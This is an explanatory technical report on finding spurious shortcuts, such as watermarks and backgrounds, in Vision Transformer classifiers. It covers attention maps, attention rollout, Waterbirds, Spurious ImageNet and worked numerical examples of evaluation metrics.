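# Detecting Spurious Shortcuts in Vision Transformer Classifiers with Interpretability Tools

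## Spurious shortcuts and the parts of a Vision Transformer

A spurious shortcut is a feature of an image that predicts the right label in a classifier's training data but has no proper connection to the task. Examples include a photographer's watermark, a stretch of water behind a bird, and a hospital's tag on an X-ray. A classifier that uses such a feature can score well on test images from the same source and then fail on images from elsewhere. Interpretability tools, which trace a prediction back to regions of the image or to parts of the network, are one way to find shortcuts before that happens. The classifiers in this report are Vision Transformers, neural networks that cut an image into small squares and process them together.

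The best-known case of a spurious shortcut predates Vision Transformers. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared a Fisher vector model with a convolutional neural network on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes of object. A Fisher vector model is an older design that condenses many small local patterns into a list of numbers and passes the list to a linear classifier. The two models had almost the same average precision (a standard benchmark score) on horses, 80.45% for the Fisher vector model and 81.60% for the network. The researchers then made heatmaps of the image regions that contributed most to each prediction. On horse photographs, the network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's heatmap was strongest over a copyright tag in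 the lower left corner.

About a fifth of the horse images carried such a tag. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the benchmark's photographs came from an automatic crawl of Flickr, where horse pictures very often had a watermark, and neither the organisers nor the participants noticed for years. Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the suspicion by editing images. When they erased the tag, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse, while the convolutional network's output was virtually unchanged. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector model classified the car as a horse.

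The Fisher vector model used more than the tag. Four fifths of the horse images had no tag, and when the researchers grouped the heatmaps by similarity, they found four patterns: horse and rider, the hurdles and other surroundings of show jumping, a tag in upright images, and a tag in wide images. A model can therefore use both a sound rule and several shortcuts for the same class.

The name "Clever Hans" comes from a horse that performed in Germany in the early 1900s and appeared to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was responding to small, involuntary changes in the questioner's posture and expression. Hans answered 50 of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner, and 2 of 35 when he could not. In machine learning, Clever Hans behaviour means that a model predicts correctly by using a shortcut.

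### Shortcuts, core features and where a cue sits

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrate the problem with a toy task. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed. At least three rules fit the training data: judging by shape, counting white pixels, and judging by location. All three also give the right answers on a test set with the same layout, so that test cannot show which rule the network learned.

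Geirhos and colleagues use "shortcut" to mean the rule. Here it means the feature that the rule uses, which in the toy task is location. The core feature is the feature of the object or condition that the label should name, which in the toy task is shape. People decide which feature is core, since the training images do not determine it. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe research communities that share one goal but use different terms, including confounders, shortcuts, simplicity bias and Clever Hans effects, and mostly cite their own members. Whatever a cue is called, its presence in the data does not show that a particular model relies on it, meaning that the output changes when the cue changes and all else stays fixed.

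Where a cue sits in the image affects which tools can expose it. A **local mark**, such as the horse tag, occupies a small area of its own. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that could identify the hospital an X-ray came from almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token on the scan. By combining this with each hospital's pneumonia rate, the classifier made reasonably good predictions despite having learned very little about the disease.

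A **background** usually covers more of the picture than the object does. Networks that recognise cows on grass may fail on a cow on a beach, and one network labelled a green hillside with no animals as a herd of grazing sheep. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the same weakness in their Fisher vector model, which recognised boats largely by the water below them and predicted "aeroplane" for a shipwreck on dry land.

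The hardest cues to locate are **properties of the whole image**, such as a colour cast, blur or texture. Geirhos and colleagues show that standard networks classify an image of a cat with the texture of elephant skin as an elephant. The misleading texture covers the same pixels as the cat's shape, so a heatmap that highlights the animal does not show whether the network used shape or texture. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, point out more generally that heatmaps do not show how attributes without a location, such as an object's size or shape, affect the output.

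Some cues fall between these categories. The convolutional network that ignored the horse tag had a shortcut for aeroplanes. The researchers had padded the photographs to make them square by repeating the border pixels, which produced bands of smooth blue on aeroplane pictures. The network used these bands, which have the fixed position of a local mark and the content of a background. All the examples so far come from convolutional networks and other earlier models, not Vision Transformers.

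### One image through ViT-B/16

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced the Vision Transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. They gave the Transformer, a network design for text, pieces of an image, called patches, in place of words. ViT-B/16 is the "Base" size of their model, with patches of 16 by 16 pixels.

The model divides an image of 224 × 224 pixels into a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. The model multiplies these by a learned matrix to get a vector, also of length 768, then adds a learned vector that encodes the patch's position in the grid to produce a patch token. The grid is coarse compared with many local marks. For example, a watermark 48 pixels wide and 16 high touches between three and eight patches, depending on how it lines up with the grid.

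The model processes one more vector, the class token, alongside the 196 patch tokens. It starts with the same value for every image, so any information it later holds about the image must come from the patch tokens.

The 197 tokens then pass through 12 layers, each with an attention step followed by a feed-forward step. In the attention step, 12 attention heads work in parallel. Each head computes three short vectors of 64 numbers from every token: a query, a key and a value. The weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ depends on how well the query of $i$ matches the key of $j$:

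$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{64})}{\sum_{m} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{64})}$$

For each receiving token, the weights are positive and sum to one. The head multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds the results, and another learned matrix converts this sum back to length 768. The weights determine how much each token contributes, and the value vectors and the last matrix determine what it contributes.

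The class token's row of weights contains 196 numbers, excluding the token's weight on itself. Laid out on the 14 × 14 grid, these numbers form an attention map. With 12 heads in each of 12 layers, the model produces 144 such maps for each image.

The feed-forward block is a two-layer network that expands each token from 768 numbers to 3,072 and then reduces it back to 768. It processes each token separately, so information moves between tokens only in the attention step. After the first layer, a patch token can already contain information from anywhere in the image. In deeper layers, its grid position therefore shows where it started but only partly indicates what information it now contains.

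Neither step overwrites a token. Each adds its output to the vector already there:

$$z' = z + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{LN}(z)), \qquad z_{\text{next}} = z' + \mathrm{FeedForward}(\mathrm{LN}(z'))$$

LN stands for layer normalisation, which rescales each token to a standard spread before the heads or the feed-forward block read it. The running sum is the residual stream. Because every step is an addition, the final state of the class token is itself a sum:

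$$z_{\text{final}} = z_{\text{start}} + \sum_{l=1}^{12}\sum_{h=1}^{12} a_{l,h} + \sum_{l=1}^{12} m_l$$

Here $a_{l,h}$ is what head $h$ in layer $l$ adds to the class token, and $m_l$ is what the feed-forward block in layer $l$ adds. For ViT-B/16, the sum has 1 + 144 + 12 = 157 terms. Each head's term is itself a sum with one term per token, the attention weight multiplied by the transformed token. Gandelsman and colleagues use this decomposition to study how individual heads affect a model's output. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) applies it to the larger ViT-L/14, which has 24 layers of 16 heads, or 384 head terms.

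The class score comes last. The model normalises the final class token to give a vector $y$, and in a fine-tuned model a single linear layer computes a score for each class $k$:

$$s_k = w_k \cdot y + b_k$$

The model predicts the class with the highest score. Each class's score is a weighted sum of the entries of $y$, so each of the 157 terms adds its own contribution, called its direct effect. The last normalisation divides by a number that depends on all the terms together, so this split is exact only if that number is held fixed. The direct effect also leaves out any change a head makes to what later layers compute.

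Some Vision Transformers have no class token and average the final patch tokens instead. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that this works about as well as using a class token, provided the learning rate is suitable. These models have no class-token attention map.

### Classification with CLIP

Much of the research on attention heads uses CLIP, which can classify images without training on the specific task. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Its image encoder, a Vision Transformer in the versions relevant here, and its text encoder produce vectors in a shared space. Training raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) for matching image-text pairs and lowers it for mismatched ones. To classify an image, a user writes one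 sentence per class, such as "A photo of a waterbird." and "A photo of a landbird.", and encodes each. CLIP predicts the class whose text vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image vector. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of everyday objects, without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images.

The text vector plays the same role as $w_k$ in an ordinary classifier, so the division into heads still applies. Each head's contribution can also be projected into the shared space and compared directly with a written description. CLIP has no training set for the particular task, so captions take the place of labels in the definition of a shortcut. If web pages that mention gulls mostly show the sea, then the sea predicts the word "gull", and CLIP can learn the association before anyone uses it to classify birds.

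### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

The standard test bed for background shortcuts is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They used hand-drawn outlines to cut birds out of photographs from one existing collection, then pasted them onto scenes from another. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water scenes show oceans or lakes, and the land scenes show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. The bird is the core feature and the background is the shortcut. Researchers also insert known cues, such as a watermark or a colour, to score detection methods.

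Two types of bird on two types of background make four groups. The training set has 4,795 images, and the smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) reports 1,199 validation images and 5,794 test images, and crops each image to 224 × 224 pixels, the size in the walk-through above. Sagawa and colleagues divided each type of bird equally between land and water in the validation and test sets, because the rare groups would otherwise be too small to measure.

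Average accuracy is the share of correct predictions over all images. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in whichever group the model does worst. Suppose a classifier faces 100 test images from each group, with these invented results:

| Group | Approximate share of training images | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 73% | 99 |
| Landbird on water | 4% | 80 |
| Waterbird on water | 22% | 95 |
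| Waterbird on land | 1% | 60 |

The worst-group accuracy is 60%, and the plain average over the 400 images is 83.5%. Weighting each group by its share of the training data raises the average to 97.0%, because the two groups with misleading backgrounds then get little weight. Sagawa and colleagues report averages weighted this way. Average accuracies from different papers are comparable only if they use the same weighting.

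The invented figures are close to real ones. In the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, a ResNet-50, which is a convolutional network, reached 97.3% average and 60.0% worst-group accuracy after fitting every training image correctly. Results for Vision Transformers vary widely. Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 that had first been trained on ImageNet-21k, a collection of about 13 million images, and measured 96.75% average and 89.30% worst-group accuracy. DeiT-B/16, which has the same architecture but was first trained on about 1.3 million images with a different scheme for altering them, reached only 85.9% and 44.6%. Convolutional networks first trained on the smaller collection had higher worst-group accuracy, at 60% to 65%. The architecture alone does not protect against a background shortcut, and the training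 before fine-tuning appears to matter a great deal.

Worst-group accuracy can detect a shortcut only if somebody already knows the cue and has labeled the images by it. Delzer and Bender found that many methods for correcting shortcuts depend on such labels, which people often cannot supply by hand, and that validation sets may contain too few images from the rare groups for reliable measurement. For PASCAL VOC, someone would have had to score horse images with and without a copyright tag separately, years before anyone had noticed the tags.

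## What it means for a classifier to rely on a shortcut

A classifier can "use" a watermark in three senses. It encodes the watermark if its internal vectors carry information about whether the mark is present. It attends to the watermark if an attention head gives the mark's patches a large weight. Its output depends on the watermark if the class scores change when someone removes only the mark from the image. Reliance means dependence in this third sense, and evidence of encoding or attention does not establish it.

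### Encoding and attention without dependence

The usual test for encoding is a linear probe. Researchers freeze the model, collect its vectors for many images, and train a linear classifier to predict the cue from those vectors. If the probe beats chance, the vectors contain the cue. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) used probes to look for traces that people can hardly see, such as JPEG compression strength and the camera model. The probes did much better than chance on both Vision Transformers and convolutional networks.

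To measure dependence, the researchers used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a test image according to the most similar images in a labelled collection. In one condition, images of the correct class had the same compression setting as the test image and all other images had a different one. In the other, they swapped the settings. If compression had no effect on similarity, accuracy would be equal in both conditions, so the gap measures how much the compression trace interferes with recognition. The gap was larger for models trained on ImageNet-21k than for those trained on the smaller ImageNet-1k, and compression settings also correlate more strongly with labels in ImageNet-21k. The test applies to the model's features, and the model's own classification layer could weight the trace differently.

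How well a network encodes a feature does not always predict how much it depends on that feature. Stojnić and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, on three sets of captioned web images in which camera settings correlated to different degrees with the topic of the caption. Stronger correlations consistently increased the interference, but the probe results showed no clear pattern. In another ResNet-50, trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, probe accuracy rose until the third of five blocks and then fell. The later blocks partly discarded information that the middle of the network held, so a successful probe on a middle layer is weak evidence about what the output depends on.

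Attention maps can also be misleading, because a token's effect on a class score depends on its value vector as well as its attention weight. Suppose a head gives weight 0.50 to a watermark patch whose transformed value would add 0.02 to the "horse" score at full weight, and weight 0.05 to a patch of mane whose value would add 3. The watermark is ten times brighter on the attention map, but it adds 0.01 to the score while the mane adds 0.15. A map can also hide a watermark's influence. The class token may give the watermark's patches no weight and still receive information about the mark from other patch tokens that picked it up in an earlier layer.

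### Measuring reliance by changing the cue

A researcher can test reliance by erasing a cue or by pasting it in, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the horse tag. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, define a number for the pasting direction, the spurious score. For a cue $c$ and a class $j$:

$$\mathrm{SC}_{c,j} = P\big(\hat{y}(x+c) = j \;\big|\; \hat{y}(x) \neq j\big)$$

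Here $x$ is an image without the cue, $x+c$ is the same image with the cue added, and $\hat{y}$ is the model's predicted class. The score is the share of images that the model assigns to class $j$ when the cue is added, among those it did not assign to $j$ without the cue.

Suppose a hospital has 260 X-rays without a tag, and a classifier labels 60 of them "pneumonia". A researcher pastes the tag onto the other 200, and the classifier now labels 180 of them "pneumonia". The spurious score is 180/200 = 0.90. The score excludes the first 60 images because the tag cannot change their label to "pneumonia" when they already have it. If they were included, a model that labelled almost everything "pneumonia" would get a high score even if the tag had no effect on it. Adebayo and colleagues use the score to sort convolutional networks into those that rely on a cue (above 0.85) and those that do not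 (below 0.1).

A high score still needs a control, because a pasted tag hides part of the image and may look unnatural. The researcher should also paste a plain grey rectangle of the same size in the same place. If 100 of the 200 images switch to "pneumonia" with the rectangle, the tag's content does not explain all of the 0.90 score.

A classifier can rely on the tag and still get a low score. The score counts only changes in the predicted diagnosis, so a tag that raises the probability of pneumonia from 0.10 to 0.45 may not affect it. The score also misses a classifier that predicts pneumonia only when it finds both a cloudy lung and a tag. Pasting the tag onto healthy lungs doesn't change that classifier's diagnosis, but erasing it from the scans of sick patients does, so erasing the cue is a separate test.

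Lower accuracy on photographs with unusual backgrounds is weaker evidence than either edit, because it compares different images. Wang, Lin and colleagues built CounterAnimal, a test set of animal photographs, in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*. They argued that tests based on the shortcuts of ImageNet models may not reveal the shortcuts in CLIP's own training data. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) re-examined CLIP's errors by masking groups of related pixels and measuring the change in the output. The earlier paper had attributed the errors on CounterAnimal mainly to background, but *Concept Regions Matter* traced them to viewpoint, the size of the animal in the picture, and confusion between similar classes. Photographs of animals in unusual places often differ from typical ones in these respects too.

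### The argument from a heatmap to a shortcut

Someone who sees a bright patch over a watermark and concludes that the model relies on a shortcut is making an argument with at least five premises:

1. The map highlights a certain region of the image.
2. The map has fidelity, meaning that the region drives the output as the map indicates.
3. The region contains the cue and no core feature.
4. The cue is not legitimate evidence for the task.
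5. The pattern holds beyond this one image.

Each premise can fail while the others hold.

People can disagree about whether a heatmap highlights the object, even when they look at the same picture. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) describes an example from an earlier search for shortcuts in ImageNet, in which five people judged whether the heatmaps for individual neurons of a convolutional network lay on or off the object. Four neurons for the class "groom" had similar heatmaps and responded to similar photographs, but majority votes labelled three of them spurious and one core. Three of the four votes were 3 to 2.

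**Fidelity.** Adebayo and colleagues found that an attribution map for a convolutional network, even when it looks clear, may point to a cue the network does not rely on. Attention maps have a further weakness, as in the mane example, because their brightness represents attention weight rather than how much a patch contributes to the prediction.

A shortcut cue and the core feature can occupy the same image region, so a highlight on that region may not reveal which one the model uses. For example, a single 16 × 16 patch can contain parts of both a flag and its flagpole, and a highlight there is compatible with a model that recognises either. Texture creates the same difficulty across a whole object. In the deeper layers of a Vision Transformer, even a token that started as a patch of only water may carry information about the bird.

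Neuhaus and colleagues accept that people rely on context too, and they call a spurious feature harmful only if it triggers the class when the object is absent. For example, a ping-pong ball looks much like other small white spheres at a distance, so a person would use a nearby table with a net as good evidence of which kind of ball it is. By this standard, a model may also use the table to tell a ping-pong ball from a golf ball, but it should not answer "ping-pong ball" for an empty table.

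The standard is still hard to apply when the harmful behaviour improves a model's benchmark score. Neuhaus and colleagues note that the puck is often invisible in the cropped ImageNet test images of the class "puck". When it is, a model can classify the image correctly only by recognising ice hockey from the players and the rink. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the task is to find pucks or to predict ImageNet's labels. Measurements of the model cannot settle this, and Adebayo and colleagues leave the judgement to domain experts.

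A shortcut may affect only part of a class. Neuhaus and colleagues found a bird feeder in about 15% of ImageNet's hummingbird training images and part of one in another 15%. A heatmap may reveal a model's reliance on feeders in one of these images but show no sign of it in a photo of a hummingbird away from feeders, so a single heatmap can't describe how the model handles the whole class.

Image edits can provide this evidence instead of a heatmap. If pasting a tag into an image changes the prediction and pasting a grey rectangle does not, the tag affects the output, whether or not any heatmap highlights it. The edit must still be tested on enough images to support a general claim, and someone must still decide whether the cue is legitimate.

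### Vision Transformers on Waterbirds and CelebA

The journal version of the study by Ghosal and colleagues confirms that ViT-B/16 reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.30% on Waterbirds, averaged over three runs. The best convolutional network also pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger BiT model, reached 80.51%. Size also mattered among Vision Transformers, with the tiny ViT-Ti/16 reaching only 71.65%.

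The researchers also tested reliance directly by placing each bird on both a water and a land background. Among the images that ViT-B/16 classified correctly, the prediction stayed the same for 93.9% of pairs. In the earlier version by Ghosal and colleagues, the figure was 92.9% for the large BiT model and 71.9% for DeiT-B/16. ViT-B/16 and BiT are only one point apart on this measure, although their worst-group accuracies differ by almost nine points. The measure averages over all correctly classified birds, so rare combinations of bird and background count for less than they do in worst-group accuracy. The number of pairs, 11,788, equals the total number of training, validation and test images in Waterbirds, so the pairs probably include birds that the models saw in training.

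Pretraining changed the results at least as much as architecture did. The journal version reports these worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds for models that differ in the collection used before fine-tuning:

| Model | Type | ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-21k |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III-Base | Vision Transformer | 69.6% | 82.5% |
| Swin-Base | Transformer with attention in local windows | 61.7% | 87.5% |
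| BiT R50x3 | Convolutional | 60.3% | 80.5% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Convolutional | 66.1% | 76.7% |

The larger collection adds 11 to 26 points, while the models within each column are 9 to 11 points apart. The first version of the study found Transformers much worse than convolutional networks after pretraining on ImageNet-1k, largely because DeiT-B/16 and its smaller variants scored low. That conclusion changes with this table, where DeiT-III, a later training recipe for much the same architecture, has the highest score in the ImageNet-1k column.

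Good pretrained features alone did not produce high worst-group accuracy. When the researchers froze ViT-B/16 and trained only a linear classifier on top, worst-group accuracy was 68.3%, 21 points below the fully fine-tuned model. They attribute the gap to what the model learns from counterexamples during fine-tuning, such as the 56 waterbirds on land. When they removed most of these 56 images, worst-group accuracy fell for both a Vision Transformer and a convolutional network. With 90% removed, the convolutional network's accuracy was close to chance. Vision Transformers appear to make better use of a few counterexamples than convolutional networks do, but they still need some.

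The training objective also affects how much a model relies on shortcuts. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) scores this reliance by removing patches. It found lower scores for a model trained with DINO, a method that uses no labels, than for two other models with the same architecture. Stojnić and colleagues likewise found DINO models less sensitive to compression and camera traces.

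Ghosal and colleagues fine-tuned models to recognise gray hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Of the 4,010 gray-haired people in the training set, 3,208 are men, so gender is the shortcut. ViT-B/16 reached 97.40% average accuracy and 94.10% worst-group accuracy, compared with 97.31% and 89.80% for the large BiT model.

Such a score does not rule out shortcuts other than gender. *Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers* reports a ViT-B/16 that scored more than 90% on both measures on CelebA, yet its detection method still found many spurious correlations, including one between shirt collars and men. When the researchers removed one shortcut, the model used another. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) describes the same pattern on ImageNet, where reducing one shortcut increased reliance on others. It also identifies a watermark shortcut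 that affects nearly every modern vision model, whatever its architecture or training set. Reducing one shortcut does not always strengthen others, though. When Stojnić and colleagues reduced models' sensitivity to JPEG compression, the models also became less sensitive to other processing and camera traces.

### Three architectures with the same planted mark

A direct comparison of architectures is less favourable to Vision Transformers. Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, trained a convolutional network, a multilayer perceptron and a Vision Transformer on four sets of small images: handwritten digits, clothing, house numbers and everyday objects. A multilayer perceptron treats the image as one long list of pixels, with no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. The researchers added a white square of 4 × 4 pixels to every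 training image, in a different position for each class, so a model could identify the class from the square's position alone.

They then compared accuracy on test images with and without the square. All three architectures were almost perfect with it and much worse without it. On all four datasets, the drop was largest for the Vision Transformer and smallest for the convolutional network. Higher learning rates (larger steps during training) and longer training both increased the drop.

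In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)*, Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) added a brightness cue. When a shortcut was present, Vision Transformers without positional encodings, the vectors that mark each patch's place in the grid, made almost no use of the real image features. These models have no direct information about where a patch came from, so the brightness cue is a more likely explanation for this result than the position cue.

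These findings are compatible with the Waterbirds results because the training conditions differ. The white square predicts the class in every training image, so no training example could teach a model that the square is unreliable. In Waterbirds, the background points to the wrong class in about 5% of the training images, and the strongest models are pretrained on millions of other photographs. The planted-mark experiments show what Vision Transformers learn from small images when a perfect shortcut is available, but not how a large pretrained model would respond to an imperfect one.

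### Spurious ImageNet: the cue without the object

Neuhaus and colleagues tested for reliance on shortcuts with natural photographs that show a cue without the object, such as a feeder without a hummingbird, or graffiti without a freight car. If a model assigns such a photograph to the object's class, it cannot be using the object.

To find candidate cues, they started from a ResNet-50 trained to resist small deliberate changes to its input. They looked for the main ways in which images of one class differ in their contribution to that class's score, using principal component analysis, a standard method for finding directions of greatest variation. This splits the score of class $k$ into a sum:

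$$f_k(x) = \sum_{l} \alpha_l^{(k)}(x) + \text{constant}$$

Each $\alpha_l^{(k)}$ is the contribution of one component. For "hummingbird", one component responded mainly to feeders. A person spent about 13 hours examining ten components for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For each component, they used the training images with the highest values of that component, heatmaps, and a synthetic image optimised to increase its value. After a second person checked the choices, 322 spurious components in 233 classes remained.

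The researchers selected 100 of these cues and collected 75 photographs for each, for a total of 7,500. Two people had to agree that a photograph showed the cue and not the object. At least two of four reference classifiers also had to assign the photograph to the object's class.

The benchmark's score is the area under the curve, or AUC. For one class, it is the chance that a randomly chosen real image of the object gets a higher class probability than a randomly chosen cue-only image. A model that never confuses the two has an AUC of 1, and chance is 0.5. Averaged over the 100 classes, Neuhaus and colleagues report:

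| Model | Type | Training data | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | ImageNet-1k | 0.851 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Convolutional | ImageNet-1k | 0.803 |
| ViT-B/16 | Vision Transformer | ImageNet-1k | 0.850 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Convolutional | ImageNet-21k, then 1k | 0.910 |
| ViT-B/16 | Vision Transformer | ImageNet-21k, then 1k | 0.917 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Vision Transformer | LAION-2B web images, then 1k | 0.912 |

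More pretraining data helped again, and Neuhaus and colleagues found no strong advantage for Transformers over convolutional networks. The comparison may still overstate how well Transformers do, because all four reference classifiers were convolutional. The collection therefore favours pictures that mislead convolutional networks and excludes cues that mislead only Transformers.

Part of the gain from ImageNet-21k comes from the larger collection having separate classes for some of the cues, including flags and bird feeders, so a model can learn that a flag is not a flagpole. ViT-B/16 had a mean AUC of 0.931 before fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k and 0.917 afterwards. For some classes, such as "flagpole" and "bakery", the AUC of fine-tuned models could still be as low as 0.5.

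A high AUC can also hide frequent errors, because it compares probabilities and does not depend on which class the model predicts. For "quill", where the cue is handwriting, ConvNeXt-L had an AUC of 0.93 but still labelled more than 70% of the cue-only pictures "quill". For "puck", the AUC was 0.69 and every cue-only picture was labelled "puck". Measuring how often a cue alone produces a wrong answer therefore requires the share of wrong predictions as well as the AUC.

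Spurious ImageNet shows that something other than the object triggers the class, but it does not isolate the cue. A photograph of a feeder may also contain red flowers, as many of the hummingbird pictures do. Pasting in or erasing one item at a time would separate the effects of the feeder and the flowers.

Later work has extended such tests to systems that give text answers to questions about images. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large vision-language models on 124 spurious patterns and found that even the strongest models of the time frequently relied on them. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples improved performance on patterns the models had not seen, but somewhat reduced overall performance. These systems combine an image encoder with a language model, and a wrong answer is not enough to tell which of the two introduced the shortcut.

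## Attention maps as evidence of a shortcut

An attention map takes little extra compute to make, because a Vision Transformer already computes the attention weights when it classifies an image. A bright patch over a watermark or a hospital tag is often the first hint of a shortcut. The strength of this evidence depends on what the weights leave out and on what information each patch token contains by the layer being mapped.

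### From attention weights to a picture

The simplest attention map shows the class token's weights in a single head. Many published maps instead average all the heads in the last layer, which can hide a specialised head. If one of 12 heads gives the patch containing a tag a weight of 0.35 and the other 11 spread their attention evenly, at about 0.005 per patch, the average weight on the tag is only 0.034.

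A last-layer map also ignores the earlier layers, in which patch tokens exchange information with each other. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced attention rollout to take those layers into account. They developed it for language models, and researchers now use it on images too. The first step is to average the heads in each layer $l$ into one matrix $A_l$. A token also keeps its old vector through the residual path, so the second step adds the identity matrix $I$ and halves the result to make each row sum to one again. The third step multiplies the matrices of all $L$ layers:

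$$\hat{A}_l = \tfrac{1}{2}A_l + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad R = \hat{A}_L \cdots \hat{A}_2\,\hat{A}_1$$

The class token's row of $R$ is the rollout map.

Take a model with two layers and three tokens: the class token, a watermark patch and a horse patch, in that order. Suppose that the averaged weights in layer 1 are as follows, with one row for each receiving token:

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.2 & 0.6 \\ 0 & 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.1 & 0.7 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat{A}_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.1 & 0.3 \\ 0 & 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.05 & 0.35 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

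In layer 2, two heads give the class token the rows (0.1, 0, 0.9) and (0.3, 0, 0.7). Their average is (0.2, 0, 0.8), and adding the residual path turns this into (0.6, 0, 0.4). The class token's rollout row is therefore

$$0.6\,(0.6,\ 0.1,\ 0.3) + 0\,(0,\ 0.9,\ 0.1) + 0.4\,(0.05,\ 0.35,\ 0.6) = (0.38,\ 0.20,\ 0.42)$$

The last-layer map gives the watermark no weight, but rollout gives it 0.20. Of this, 0.06 reached the class token directly in layer 1. The other 0.14 went through the horse patch, which attended heavily to the watermark in layer 1. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) describes the same calculation as multiplying the weights along each path and summing over the paths.

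Two display steps also affect what a viewer sees. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) enlarges the 14 × 14 rollout map to 224 × 224 pixels by interpolation and rescales it so that the lowest value is 0 and the highest is 1. Interpolation produces smooth shapes that look more precise than the 16-pixel patches they come from. Rescaling makes at least one patch fully bright in every image, even when the weights are almost equal.

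### What the weights leave out

In the earlier example of the watermark and the mane, a large weight multiplied a value vector that added little. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi et al., 2020) measured a similar effect in the language model BERT by comparing each attention weight with the length of the transformed vector it multiplies. BERT's heads often give large weights to separator tokens, which mark the end of a passage. For these tokens, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens. The heads gave the separators a lot of weight but took little information from them. Multiplying the weight by the vector's length corrects for this, although the effect on a class score also depends on the vector's direction.

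Besides the value vectors, rollout leaves out the output projections, normalisation layers and feed-forward blocks, as *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) points out. A feed-forward block can amplify or erase what a head has just added to a token, and neither change appears in $R$. Rollout also assumes an equal split between attention and the residual path, but a head's output may be much smaller or larger than the vector it is added to.

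Neither kind of map uses the class vector $w_k$, so an image's map for "horse" is identical to its map for "sports car". Attention weights are also never negative, so a patch that counts against a class can be as bright as one that counts for it. When rollout pictures from Ghosal and colleagues show attention on the bird rather than the background, the background may still affect the "waterbird" score.

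Abnar and Zuidema themselves advised caution with rollout because it makes many simplifying assumptions. In their small language model, rollout agreed with the effect of blanking out each word much better than raw last-layer attention did. But on a second task, both correlated very weakly with another measure of importance.

### Whether a late patch token still represents its patch

When we use a late layer's attention map to show where in the image a model attends, we assume that each patch token still represents its own square of the image. In language models, tokens quickly mix in information from other tokens. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) estimated that a token's own input accounts for a median of only 30.6% of its vector after the first layer, although the original word can often still be identified in much later layers.

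Vision Transformers seem to preserve location fairly well. When *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion* (2024) altered some of a Vision Transformer's internal tokens and reconstructed the image from them, only the matching patches were damaged. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) found that patch tokens keep spatial information into the deep layers, but the last layer mixes them. After that layer, a single patch token correctly classified 75.75% of the validation images, averaged over patch positions, so a token at the edge of the image could identify an object in the middle.

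A token can keep information about its own patch and still gain information about the rest of the image. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) scored each patch token by its cosine similarity to the final class token. The highest-scoring patch was inside the object's bounding box in 42.7% of images for a Vision Transformer and 68.4% for a convolutional ResNet. Taken alone, the Vision Transformer's lower rate looks like heavy reliance on backgrounds.

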